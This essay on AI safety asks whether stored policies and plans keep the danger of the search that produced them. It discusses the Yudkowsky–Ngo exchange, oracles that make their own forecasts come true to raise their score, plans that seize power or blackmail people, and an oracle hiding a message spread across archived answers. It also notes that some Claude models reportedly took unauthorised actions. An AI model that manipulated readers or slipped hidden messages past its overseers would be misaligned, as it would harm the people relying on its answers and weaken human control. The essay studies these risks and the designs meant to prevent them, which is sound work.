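A policy whose score grows faster than the score from repeating any single action can't be a table. The post proves that a simple kind of machine with finitely many internal states can carry out such a policy only if it contains at least two loops that lead to different actions. The loops let the machine treat infinitely many inputs alike because those inputs share a pattern. This is some way short of agency, as the post acknowledges, but it does show that a table, which can match any agent on the inputs it lists, does no better on other inputs than a device that always does the same thing.

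### How the definitions class the table

Researchers disagree about whether a policy stored as a lookup table is goal-directed, mainly because some define goal-directedness only by behaviour and others look at how the behaviour is produced.

The behavioural approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat if it is cold" is as short a description as "keep the room near the set temperature". A large chess endgame table clearly qualifies, since "it is trying to win" is far shorter than a list of its rows.

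*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer considers two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. In the first, the system is a device, described by listing which output follows which input. In the second, it is an agent that has a particular goal and usually takes the best action for it. The observer starts by giving each kind a probability of one half, then updates the probabilities as the system acts.

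Their test world is a grid on which a triangle moves among four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible devices. Specifying one of them takes 48 bits, but picking one of the four balloons as a goal takes only 2. If both explanations fit a run of moves equally well, the goal is usually the shorter one. Orseau and colleagues also mention the policy network in AlphaGo, which can choose strong moves from fixed weights without looking ahead. The goal of winning is a much shorter description of the network than its weights are. By the same reasoning, a huge table of winning moves counts as an agent, though a small table of reactions counts as a device.

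MacDermott and colleagues' measure depends only on which actions a system takes in which situations, so a lookup table gets the same score as a search program that makes the same choices. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. For ten choices between two moves, it is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, and a table reaches it if each choice has a single best answer and the table always gives it. A table that always gives the worst answer gets the same score, because consistent failure is no more likely to happen by accident than consistent success.

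*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse goes right because the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would go left instead. A thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

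Kenton and colleagues say the same about policies that AI systems learn in training. They count the training process as an agent, but in general not the frozen policy. A stored table is like the frozen policy in this respect. They add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about tracing a table's competence. They also criticise Orseau and colleagues for considering only what a system actually does, because a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe might then count as an agent.

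Other researchers look inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, count a system as an optimizer only if it searches. Another method trains classifiers to recognise goal-directedness in a neural network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that it is also hard to tell where goal-directedness begins with this kind of method. Such classifiers are no use on a plain table, because its only internal activity is finding a row.

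| Definition | What it examines | How it classes a competent table in use |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Whether a goal or a list of reactions better explains the behaviour | An agent if the table is large, a device if it is small |
| MacDermott and colleagues | How well a goal predicts the choices | As goal-directed as a search that makes the same choices |
| Kenton and colleagues | Whether the policy would adapt if actions had different effects | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with the process that made it |
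| Hubinger and colleagues | Whether the system searches internally | Not an optimizer |

The behavioural definitions are the better guide to risk as long as the situations that arise are listed in the table. A person playing against an endgame table should expect it to win, however it works internally. If the world changes in a way the table's makers did not foresee, the definition from Kenton and colleagues is more useful, because it implies that the table will keep giving the same outputs as before.

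### A stored policy that steers aircraft

Aviation authorities have accepted a stored policy for a task on which lives depend. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) advises pilots in roughly the last minute before a possible collision. The older system, TCAS, uses a large set of hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the developers of ACAS X replaced those rules with a table of numbers.

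The developers fill the table with dynamic programming, a method that starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. A much simplified version shows the steps. Suppose a collision costs 100 and each instruction to climb or descend costs 1. Between one step and the next, the height difference between two aircraft stays the same with probability ½ and goes up or down by 1 with probability ¼ each. A climb adds 1 to it and a descent subtracts 1. The aircraft collide if the difference is 0 when they meet. The table below gives the expected costs. It leaves out descending, which is never cheaper than climbing at these heights:

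| Height above the other aircraft | One step left, no advice | One step left, climb | Two steps left, no advice | Two steps left, climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 26 | 13.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 7 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The computer calculates the columns for one step left, then uses them to calculate the columns for two steps left. If the difference is 0 with two steps left and the computer gives no advice, the difference will still be 0 half the time, and the best choice from there has a penalty of 26. Otherwise the aircraft will be 1 above or 1 below the other, and climbing or descending further away has a penalty of 1. The average penalty for giving no advice is therefore 13.5. Advising a climb is better, with a penalty of only 8. At a difference of 2, giving no advice is better.

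The real table for vertical manoeuvres uses the height difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time until they come too close horizontally. The model behind it includes random accelerations by the other aircraft and pilots who are slow to respond. The model penalises a collision heavily, and it gives smaller penalties for giving advice, strengthening it and reversing it. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the best entry is to give no advice when neither climbing nor descending can prevent a collision. Like some others, this result looks odd at first, but an observer who knew the penalties could have predicted it, since advice that can't help only adds a penalty.

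In flight, the computer averages the table's values over several possible states, because the sensors are imprecise. A tracking program supplies these states and a probability for each. In the simplified version, suppose two steps are left and the difference is either 0 or 2. If the chance of 0 is 20 per cent, the average cost is 2.9 for no advice and 2.4 for a climb, so the system advises a climb. At 10 per cent, the costs are about 1.6 and 1.7, so it gives no advice. ACAS X then adds costs that depend on the flight, for example to discourage descending near the ground or choosing a manoeuvre that conflicts with the other aircraft's. Changes to the tracker or the added costs can therefore change the advice while the table stays the same.

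*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that the horizontal tables alone take up several gigabytes in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which is hard for typical onboard computers to handle. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a neural network that approximates the table and performs as well in simulation. According to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), such a network cuts the storage by a factor of 1,000. However, the developers no longer have a separate row to inspect for each situation. The 2026 paper instead proposes binary decision diagrams, which represent the table as a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and includes a way to verify the result.

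Developers tested the table by alternating between simulated encounters and adjustments to the logic for 15 months. During the development of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, they flew 279 scripted encounters and then flew the system across the United States for nine months, which revealed that the alert logic and the tracker still needed changes. Researchers have tested the networks with formal methods, which can cover every input in a given range. Katz and colleagues give the example of checking whether a network always advises going up when both aircraft are level and the other one is below. But much of this research uses open-source networks that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes as proof-of-concept versions inspired by early prototypes. A proof about one of these networks does not carry over to the certified system, and it covers only the properties that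 someone thought to state.

ACAS X can't revise its own table. Each aircraft broadcasts a report whenever the system tells a pilot to manoeuvre, and regulators and researchers study these reports for problems. If they want different behaviour, engineers compute a new table and upload it. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the table is an agent when combined with these engineers, but not on its own.

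### What the table keeps and what it loses

A table in use has two of the five abilities that a fixed schedule lacks, because it responds to observations and corrects its course. It may have two more, gathering resources and resisting interruption, if its rows cover them. A producer could write a row for buying more computing power when money is available, or for locking the door when someone approaches the switch, and in those situations the table would act as effectively as the producer. It can't change itself or invent a response to a situation that nobody foresaw.

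These two losses make a stored policy easier to stop. A running system that loses a contest may try something else the next time, but a table repeats its mistake whenever the same situation comes up. People can also read the rows to find a situation the table doesn't cover, then create that situation. A table is also hard to repurpose. To make the random-walk controller aim at 50, someone can change one number in its program, but they would have to rewrite every row of the table.

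A table can be safer than the system that filled it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with a misaligned objective may still behave helpfully, because helping serves its purposes for now. A table of such a system's answers doesn't contain the objective, so it has no hidden aim to pursue in a new situation. The table would still include any harmful answers the system gave during recording.

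All of this holds only if each row contains an action that the executor can take directly. If the action is "start the planner and do what it recommends", following the row restarts the search, which may find new strategies. The same is true if the action is to write new rows.

The size of the table further limits these advantages. People can list every situation for a chess endgame or for two aircraft a minute apart, but not for a conversation, a business or a war. A stored policy for these larger tasks has to be a compact program that computes its responses, and it will also respond to inputs its makers never considered. With a plain table, they could at least have set a default action for those inputs.

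## Whether a stored plan carries the danger of the search that found it

Nobody can list every situation that might come up while curing a disease or founding a company, so an archive for such goals would mostly hold plans, which are lists of steps for people to follow. A plan can't correct its own course, but some researchers argue that it may still be nearly as dangerous as the system that wrote it, because the danger comes from how the system selected the plan.

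### A system that only writes plans

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued about this in a long exchange of online messages. Ngo was more hopeful than Yudkowsky that people could build AI that understands the world very well without pursuing goals in it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) hosted the conversation, and its director, Nate Soares, moderated.

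Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at, instead of carrying them out. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans that people saw. He thought that if it searches through possible courses of events and outputs those that score highly, calling it a source of knowledge changes nothing. He gave the example of a superintelligence that designs microscopic machines and specifies them as strands of DNA. He saw no obvious difference in safety between the system sending the code straight to a laboratory and a person reading it and retyping it into an email.

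Ngo pointed out that the brain's visual system recognises objects without choosing them for their consequences, and asked why a planner couldn't select plans the same way. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for water that isn't wet. He argued that a plan is a path towards some outcome, so anything that reliably produces good plans selects for outcomes, even if it has no thoughts.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a broken time machine. A standard example of an AI with a worthless goal is one that tries to maximise the number of paperclips. Yudkowsky replaced this AI with a mindless machine whose outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. If microscopic machines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the time machine may emit instructions for building them. It doesn't want to harm the programmers or know that they exist. Their deaths would help to produce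 paperclips even if nothing had thought of it, which Yudkowsky called "a fact about reality".

The illustration shows that a plan can be dangerous even if nothing that produced it meant harm. But it exaggerates the danger of a stored plan, because the time machine's outputs are already fitted to everything that will happen. In the random walk described earlier, a fixed plan fitted to all 100 random moves could cancel them and finish exactly at 0, but the best plan a real planner could write misses by about 10. Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence would be nowhere near as powerful as the time machine, since it couldn't pick the winning numbers in a truly random lottery without rigging it.

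### Plans for situations that nobody is in

Ngo then proposed a planner that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan. If people give it only imaginary situations, it writes plans that would work in them, without trying to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible in principle and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Training on imaginary situations might not produce a system whose goals concern only those situations. A plan that would kill its readers or damage their minds in the imaginary situation might also do so in the real world. If someone described the real world to the planner as its next imaginary situation, it would become the dangerous kind of planner without any internal change.

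Operators can remove this last worry by destroying the planner and keeping only an archive of its plans, because nobody can then ask the planner about the real world. A plan's usefulness and its danger both depend on how closely the imaginary situation resembles ours. A cancer treatment designed for an imaginary country whose people have human bodies would work here too, with the same side effects. A scheme for manipulating that country's health minister would probably fail here, because our minister is a different person. Imaginary situations therefore give some protection against plots that depend on particular people, but hardly any against a harmful drug or machine.

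Soares said some readers would still see a difference between a system that describes plans and one that executes them. Yudkowsky agreed there is a difference, but said a single command would turn the planner into the dangerous system. Tallinn had made the same point with his small program that sends whatever packets a predictor recommends.

### The argument in three steps

Nobody in the conversation set out the argument as a list, and Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument. A reconstruction needs at least three premises:

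1. Hard goals need strong search.
2. Most plans that would achieve a hard goal involve gathering power, usually in ways that ignore what people value.
3. A plan has its effects whoever carries it out.

If all three are true, a system that searches well enough to find a plan for a hard goal will probably find a dangerous one, and saving the plan to a file won't make it safe. The premise about power comes mainly from a later LessWrong post by Raemon, *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about the exchange.

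### What a strong search leaves in the file

Yudkowsky said that the danger depends on how hard a system has to work to find a plan. He joked that he could easily write a safe program that outputs a plan for saving the world, because it would only have to print an instruction telling Ngo to do so. To find a plan that people could follow but couldn't have found themselves, however, a system must model many complicated things and select a path through them, and it may not be aiming for exactly the outcome people hoped for.

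A calculation shows what happens when the aim is slightly off. Suppose a producer compares a million plans. Each has a true value, meaning how good it would be for the people who asked, but the producer can only estimate it:

score = true value + error

Suppose the true values and the errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A score is the sum of the two, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of a million draws from a bell curve is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan's score averages 4.86 × 1.41, or about 6.9. Since true value and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that on average, so the winning plan's true value averages only about 3.4.

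| Plans compared | Selection strength | Winner's average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 6.88 | 3.44 |

A stronger search finds a better plan but also overestimates its value by more, and that error stays in the stored file after the system that produced it stops. A running system might detect that results were falling short of its forecast and switch to another plan. People using an archive can do something similar if it also contains the runners-up. If they score the top plan again by an independent method, they should expect a result near 3.4, and one of the other plans may then look better.

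So far the error causes only disappointment, because a plan worth 3.4 is still better than 99.9 per cent of the million. The result is much worse if a few plans have scores that are badly wrong. Suppose one plan in 100,000 has a harmful side effect that is scored as a benefit, adding 20 points. A search through 100 plans has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such a plan. A search through a million will find about ten and almost certainly choose one of them. That plan will score about 22, but its true value will be about 1 before subtracting the harm from the side effect, and no one could tell this from the score.

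These errors can occur even if the producer doesn't want anything, though a producer with motives of its own could make them worse. The flaw comes from searching for high scores, and it stays in the file after the producer is deleted. In this limited sense, a stored plan carries some of the danger of the search that found it.

Ngo suggested letting only the broad outline of each plan through. If a system may only name one of eight options, its answer can reflect at most 3 bits of selection, however long it searched. But the limit soon stops mattering as answers get longer. A 200-word plan in the 850-word vocabulary of Basic English could hold more than 1,900 bits, about a hundred times the selection in the million-plan example. Yudkowsky objected that people should already have found any plan simple enough to follow from an outline. He was probably right about plans to save the world, but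 his objection doesn't apply to every useful answer. A laboratory might have eight candidate drugs and money to test only one, and a 3-bit answer could save it years.

### Whether most working plans gather power

Wentworth imagined a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most of the plans that might work would involve acquiring resources, and most would rely on agents that pursue goals, because both help with almost any difficult project. Wentworth argued that most ways of acquiring resources are hostile to human values, because those values are complicated and a plan can succeed without respecting them. The plans are hostile even before anyone chooses one or acts on it, so an honest oracle asked for a plan that works will still probably give a hostile one.

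A rough calculation illustrates the point about complexity. Suppose people care about 20 things that the request doesn't mention, such as patients' consent and clean rivers, and a working plan has an even chance of respecting each. If these chances are independent, the share of working plans that respect all 20 is

1 / 2²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

The careful researcher Raemon imagined, who reads the plans and throws away the unfriendly ones, may be unable to tell which are unfriendly and may have to read an enormous number to find a good one. If only one plan in a million is good, a set of 100 would almost certainly contain none, whereas Wentworth thought that many people picture asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

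The argument is weakest in its step from the list to the search, because Wentworth's list counts every plan once and no real system picks plans at random from such a list. A system that has learned from human writing will mostly propose the kinds of plans that people write, which tend to include consent forms because real trials do. The figure of one in a million could therefore be far too pessimistic for a weak search that stays close to human examples. A stronger search is more likely to move away from those examples and, as the previous calculation showed, to find plans that score higher than they should.

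The danger of a stored plan also depends heavily on the request. Someone who asks for the plan most likely to work will get the one at the top of Wentworth's list, where control of a few more hospitals might raise the chance of success from 99 per cent to 99.9. Someone who asks for any plan with a fair chance and a fixed budget may get an ordinary clinical trial. One commenter on the post granted that a system with enough resources for its problem might just solve it, but thought this rare for anything worth doing. For an archive, the best response is to make narrower requests, because the claim that most working plans gather power is much more plausible for "cure cancer" than for "find a molecule that blocks this protein".

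Yudkowsky argued that an AI that learns to drive red cars will almost inevitably be able to drive blue ones, because both tasks use the same skills. Similarly, an AI that learns to design microscopic machines may pick up general skills that also work for manipulating people. This is a good reason to worry while the AI is running, but a weaker reason to worry about the archive of its outputs, which contains only particular answers and can't apply the AI's skills to a new task.

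### Who carries out the plan

Yudkowsky's example of the retyped DNA code is convincing because the person retyping it does nothing but pass it on. People who carry out a longer plan can stop when they see where it is going. Suppose a plan does its harm over 20 steps and at each step its users have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing that something is wrong. The chance that they notice before the end is

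1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If all the harm happens in one step, they have only a 5 per cent chance. Their ability to stop therefore offers real protection against a slow takeover of an industry, but very little against a harmful organism that a laboratory makes in an afternoon. Even the 64 per cent may be too high, because a search that scores plans by what happens when people carry them out will favour plans that people don't interrupt, as Armstrong argued with his list of murders.

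Plans also become outdated, and as described earlier, this happens fastest when rivals can react to them. This weakens the three-step argument, because plans that involve gaining power usually meet opposition.

A stored plan can keep working as conditions change if one of its early steps starts something that can adapt. "Set up an AI agent, give it this budget and tell it to win the market" takes one line and needs no revision, since the agent will handle whatever happens. Raemon expected an oracle's plan for curing cancer to work through agents of this kind. People reading a stored plan for a hard goal should therefore look first for any step that creates or empowers a running system, because that step would restore the feedback that storage removed.

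The answer to Yudkowsky's question depends on the plan. A stored plan can be safer than a running system because it can't be revised in response to feedback once its producer stops, and because whoever carries it out can stop. These differences matter for long plans that face human opposition, but they matter little for a design that takes effect in one step through physics or chemistry.

### Ngo's list of tasks

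In a reply to Raemon's post, Ngo asked readers to replace "cure cancer" with other tasks and see whether the argument still worked. He thought it failed for the first three tasks but granted, for the sake of argument, that it worked for the last. The right-hand column below adds what determines whether each task has succeeded.

| Task | Ngo's view of the argument | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
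| Beat a chess grandmaster | Clearly fails | The rules of chess |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely fails | Readers |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Probably fails | The rules of logic |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open | Customers and competitors |
| Cure cancer | Open | Patients' bodies |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open | Customers, competitors and governments |
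| Take over the United States | Open | Everyone who resists |
| Solve the alignment problem | Open | How future AI systems behave |
| Take over the galaxy | Works, for the sake of argument | Anyone or anything in the way |

The argument has the same form for every task, so Ngo asked what makes curing cancer different from winning at chess. People need a lot of drive and persistence to cure diseases, but that may be because evolution didn't shape human brains for abstract thought. Programs beat us at chess without such drive, and he asked why they couldn't also beat us at medicine. He also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's line between safe and dangerous tasks seemed to fall within the human range, between tasks most people could do and tasks Einstein could do.

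One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably do it, while starting a company is both hard and closely involved with the real world. Ngo agreed that this made sense but asked why danger should begin at that level and not with tasks half as hard or ten times as hard. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but thought that a company selling a real product against established competitors must be above it, because a system that can outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general.

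Other commenters argued that even chess was unsafe. One imagined an oracle that maximises the chance of beating a grandmaster. It advises its user to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went, and the grandmaster, realising that the user knows about an affair, loses on purpose. The oracle can find this plan only if it may choose what people say as well as which pieces they move. An ordinary chess program considers only moves, so it won't find blackmail however hard it searches. Ngo replied to such objections that he was asking about the first AI able to do a task well, and that everyone agreed an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be dangerous with almost any task.

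### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematician working with an AI system has since completed the third task on Ngo's list. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He wrote it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

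Claude is a general-purpose language model that people also use as an agent, and some Claude models took the unauthorised actions described earlier. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude to the proof through months of repeated work, whereas most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The mathematician Steven Strogatz credited both Alpöge's skill in using AI and Claude's speed (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

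An earlier attempt to prove the hypothesis had failed. Anthropic reported in August that an unreleased research version of Claude had instead improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros are where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 per cent. The proof is a stored output, but a person and a running model produced it by responding to each other for months.

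The result supports Ngo's guess about this row of the list. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls a scenario from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware for the calculation. The first AI that could prove it, with an expert's help, did so without seizing anything. Ngo had also noted that humans took over the world before they could prove the hypothesis, because evolution shaped them more for building civilisations than for mathematics. He expected that AI systems could be relatively better at science than at taking over, and in this case AI proved the hypothesis before any takeover.

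The proof gives less support to his wider hope that systems good at science will be less agentic. Claude can both do mathematics and act as an agent, so the proof doesn't show that mathematical ability can develop without agency. It also doesn't show that the two must come together, because AI companies train their models for both. A system trained only on mathematics would have been a better test.

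The proof doesn't refute Yudkowsky either, because in 2021 he had made an exception for proofs that a machine can check. He took the proof as a warning. In the reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that people had named the hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI more than they had any other mathematical problem. He expected the methods behind the proof to work for anything developers can test, including improving AI. He compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which isn't weapons-grade but shows that the process works.

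Williams raises the opposite possibility, that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky and Williams are discussing what later producers will be able to do, which one proof can't settle. Forecasts are also little help in drawing a line by difficulty. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

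For stored plans, the proof is most useful as evidence about the three premises. It confirms that a very hard goal took a strong search, but the other two premises barely apply to it. The steps of a Lean proof don't gather resources or persuade anyone, and nobody has to carry them out. The score is also nearly free of error, because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Without scoring error, the winning plan in the million-plan example would be as good as its score indicated.

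Even here, the search did poorly on qualities its score left out. Lean doesn't reward a proof for being short or easy to read. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. The extra length of a proof means a lot of unnecessary reading, but the score for a company plan or a plan for a cure may leave out people's safety.

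The proof is therefore evidence against the idea that difficulty alone makes an answer dangerous, and it supports the commenter's claim that isolation matters too. We can infer little from it about companies, because their success depends on customers and competitors. Curing cancer falls between the two. Finding a molecule that binds to a particular protein is closer to the proof, because the answer is a fixed object that people can test, while getting every patient to take the drug is closer to founding a company. People using an archive can ask for the molecule and plan the rest themselves, though they would still have to find out what else the molecule does in the body.

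## What the system was rewarded for when it wrote the answers

A search can overrate a plan even if the system that produced it has no motive to mislead anyone, but some systems may have one. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their outputs and strengthening whatever led to high scores, and a system trained this way may learn to choose the answers it expects to score best. If the score depends on what happens after people read an answer, the system can raise its score by choosing answers that influence the readers. Those answers can still influence readers after the system is switched off, because it chose them before the shutdown.

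### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose people ask an AI how likely a bank is to fail this year. In December they score the forecast by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse ones score below 0. If forecasts can't affect the bank, this rule rewards honesty, because the AI gets the highest expected score by giving its real estimate.

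Now suppose the bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing if its customers stay calm. A forecast of 20 per cent keeps them calm, and its expected score is

0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.50

A forecast of 99 per cent makes customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank then fails 99 per cent of the time. The expected score rises to

0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ −0.06

An AI that aims for high scores will therefore ruin the bank. Deleting it in January, as soon as it has written the forecast, wouldn't stop the customers from panicking. Comparing the forecast with events wouldn't expose the problem either, because the forecast would be accurate.

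In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. Their larger worry is that, because ordinary life is hard to predict, a very capable system that steered towards predictability might favour a world in which people are dead or tightly controlled.

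Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 10 per cent, the chance becomes 10 per cent, and the same is true of 80 and 90 per cent. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, 10 and 90 per cent tie for the best expected score, at about −0.33, so whatever breaks the tie largely decides the company's future. Heitzig sees the danger in letting the system choose among answers that would all come true. He doesn't object to the influence itself, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answer.

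The incentive to steer readers is strong for forecasts, advice and anything that people score by how much they like it. It is much weaker for proofs and molecules, because the proof checker Lean can verify a proof and a laboratory can test whether a molecule binds to a protein, and neither result depends on a reader's opinion.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and a co-author, Xavier O'Rorke, proposed two oracle designs that limit this incentive. One is the counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

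1. The oracle writes an answer, and nobody looks at it yet.
2. A random device "erases" the answer with a small probability *e*, such as 1 per cent. This means hiding it from everyone except a simple scoring program.
3. If the device erases the answer, people wait for the outcome and the program computes the score, which becomes the oracle's reward.
4. If the device doesn't erase the answer, people read it and use it, and the oracle's reward is 0 whatever happens.

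The expected reward is therefore:

*e* × expected score if erased + (1 − *e*) × 0

Readers' reactions could only matter in the second term, which is always 0. The size of *e* doesn't affect which answer is best, because it multiplies every answer's expected score by the same amount. In the bank example:

| Forecast of failure | Expected score if people read it | Expected score if nobody reads it |
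|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 99% | −0.06 | −3.69 |

An ordinary oracle scores best by forecasting 99 per cent, because people who read the forecast can panic and make it come true. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads. Those can't start a panic, so it scores best by forecasting 20 per cent.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams the design with two copies of the world, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. No path leads from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the answer is erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. The same paper says the design suits warnings because people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can stop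 from coming true.

The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it. Heitzig objects that once someone does, that world is no longer ours. If a forecast of even a 20 per cent chance of failure frightens the bank's customers, the true chance is higher than the oracle said. This is a serious fault in a forecast for the public, but a minor one if a single regulator reads it and quietly inspects the bank.

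### Choosing from a short list

The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets readers react but limits what the oracle can tell them. People draw up a list of *n* options and the oracle names one. Its answer therefore carries at most log₂(*n*) bits, which for a short list is too few to hold a persuasive letter.

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask either kind of oracle. The announcement, *Contest*, gives the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The low-bandwidth oracle names a team, an answer of about 20 bits. People pick another team at random and reward the oracle if they judge a year later that its choice did better. The oracle's endorsement might help that team do better, for instance by attracting better staff. So although the short answer limits the oracle's influence, the oracle still has an incentive to use the influence it has.

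The counterfactual oracle needs a more roundabout question. People commit that, if they don't see its answer, they will fund two random teams for a year and then compare them. They ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the other.

One entrant suggested asking the low-bandwidth oracle for the most serious bug in a piece of software. Each possible answer pairs a location in the code with a type of bug, and experts then look for that bug in that place. This suits the design because the experts can check the answer without trusting the oracle. Another entrant proposed having the counterfactual oracle predict future news articles, partly to get early warning of disasters. This entrant also noticed that the oracle won't predict a disaster severe enough to destroy its own scoring equipment, because it would then receive no score. People could feel falsely secure when the oracle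 doesn't warn them of such a disaster.

Armstrong intended both designs to be episodic. An episodic oracle answers one question, receives its reward before anyone asks another, and is motivated only to do well on that question. Without this restriction, it could give a worse answer to one question in order to get easier questions later.

### Putting the answers in an archive

An archive weakens the limit on answer length. An archive of 1,000 answers, each chosen from 1,024 options, can carry 10,000 bits, although each answer carries at most 10. That is enough for about 1,000 words of Basic English. An oracle could in principle spread a message over hundreds of answers that each look harmless.

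Episodic reward is the main protection against an oracle spreading a message across several answers. If the oracle changes an answer to carry part of a message, it lowers its expected reward for that answer and gains nothing elsewhere. But if operators reward the oracle for the archive as a whole, perhaps by asking customers how useful they found it, the protection disappears. Operators should therefore score each answer separately and, where they can, check it before asking the next question.

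The counterfactual oracle has a different problem, because people who build archives tend to keep copies of everything. With 1,000 questions and *e* at 1 per cent, the device will erase about ten answers. If anyone reads a backup copy of an erased answer before the score is final, the design fails, because the reader's reaction can affect the score. The copy must stay sealed for a year if the question is about next year's harvest, and for decades if it is about the climate in 2050, long after the operators meant to switch the producer off. The contest rules require a reward by the end of each episode, so for slow questions someone has to estimate the score early, and the oracle is then rewarded for matching the estimate instead of the truth.

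### Repeated questions and other oracles

Operators will want to know the answers that the device erased. Rubi and Johannes expect them to ask the same question again, perhaps reworded, so that people read the oracle's view after all. If operators ask every question twice and *e* is 1 per cent, whenever the device erases one answer, there is a 99 per cent chance that people read the other. Nearly all the scores then come from cases in which readers could react.

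The operators can prevent this by erasing both copies together, provided they recognise that the questions are the same. Recognising this is easy for a rephrased question but harder for a related one, such as whether the bank's chief executive will resign.

A similar problem arises between companies. In another of Rubi and Johannes's examples, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast but people read the other's. The two forecasts are stable only if they are self-fulfilling, so the pair can behave like one ordinary oracle. An oracle that predicts a world without oracles would solve this, but Rubi and Johannes write that nobody knows how to train one. It would also be less useful, because that world may differ greatly from ours.

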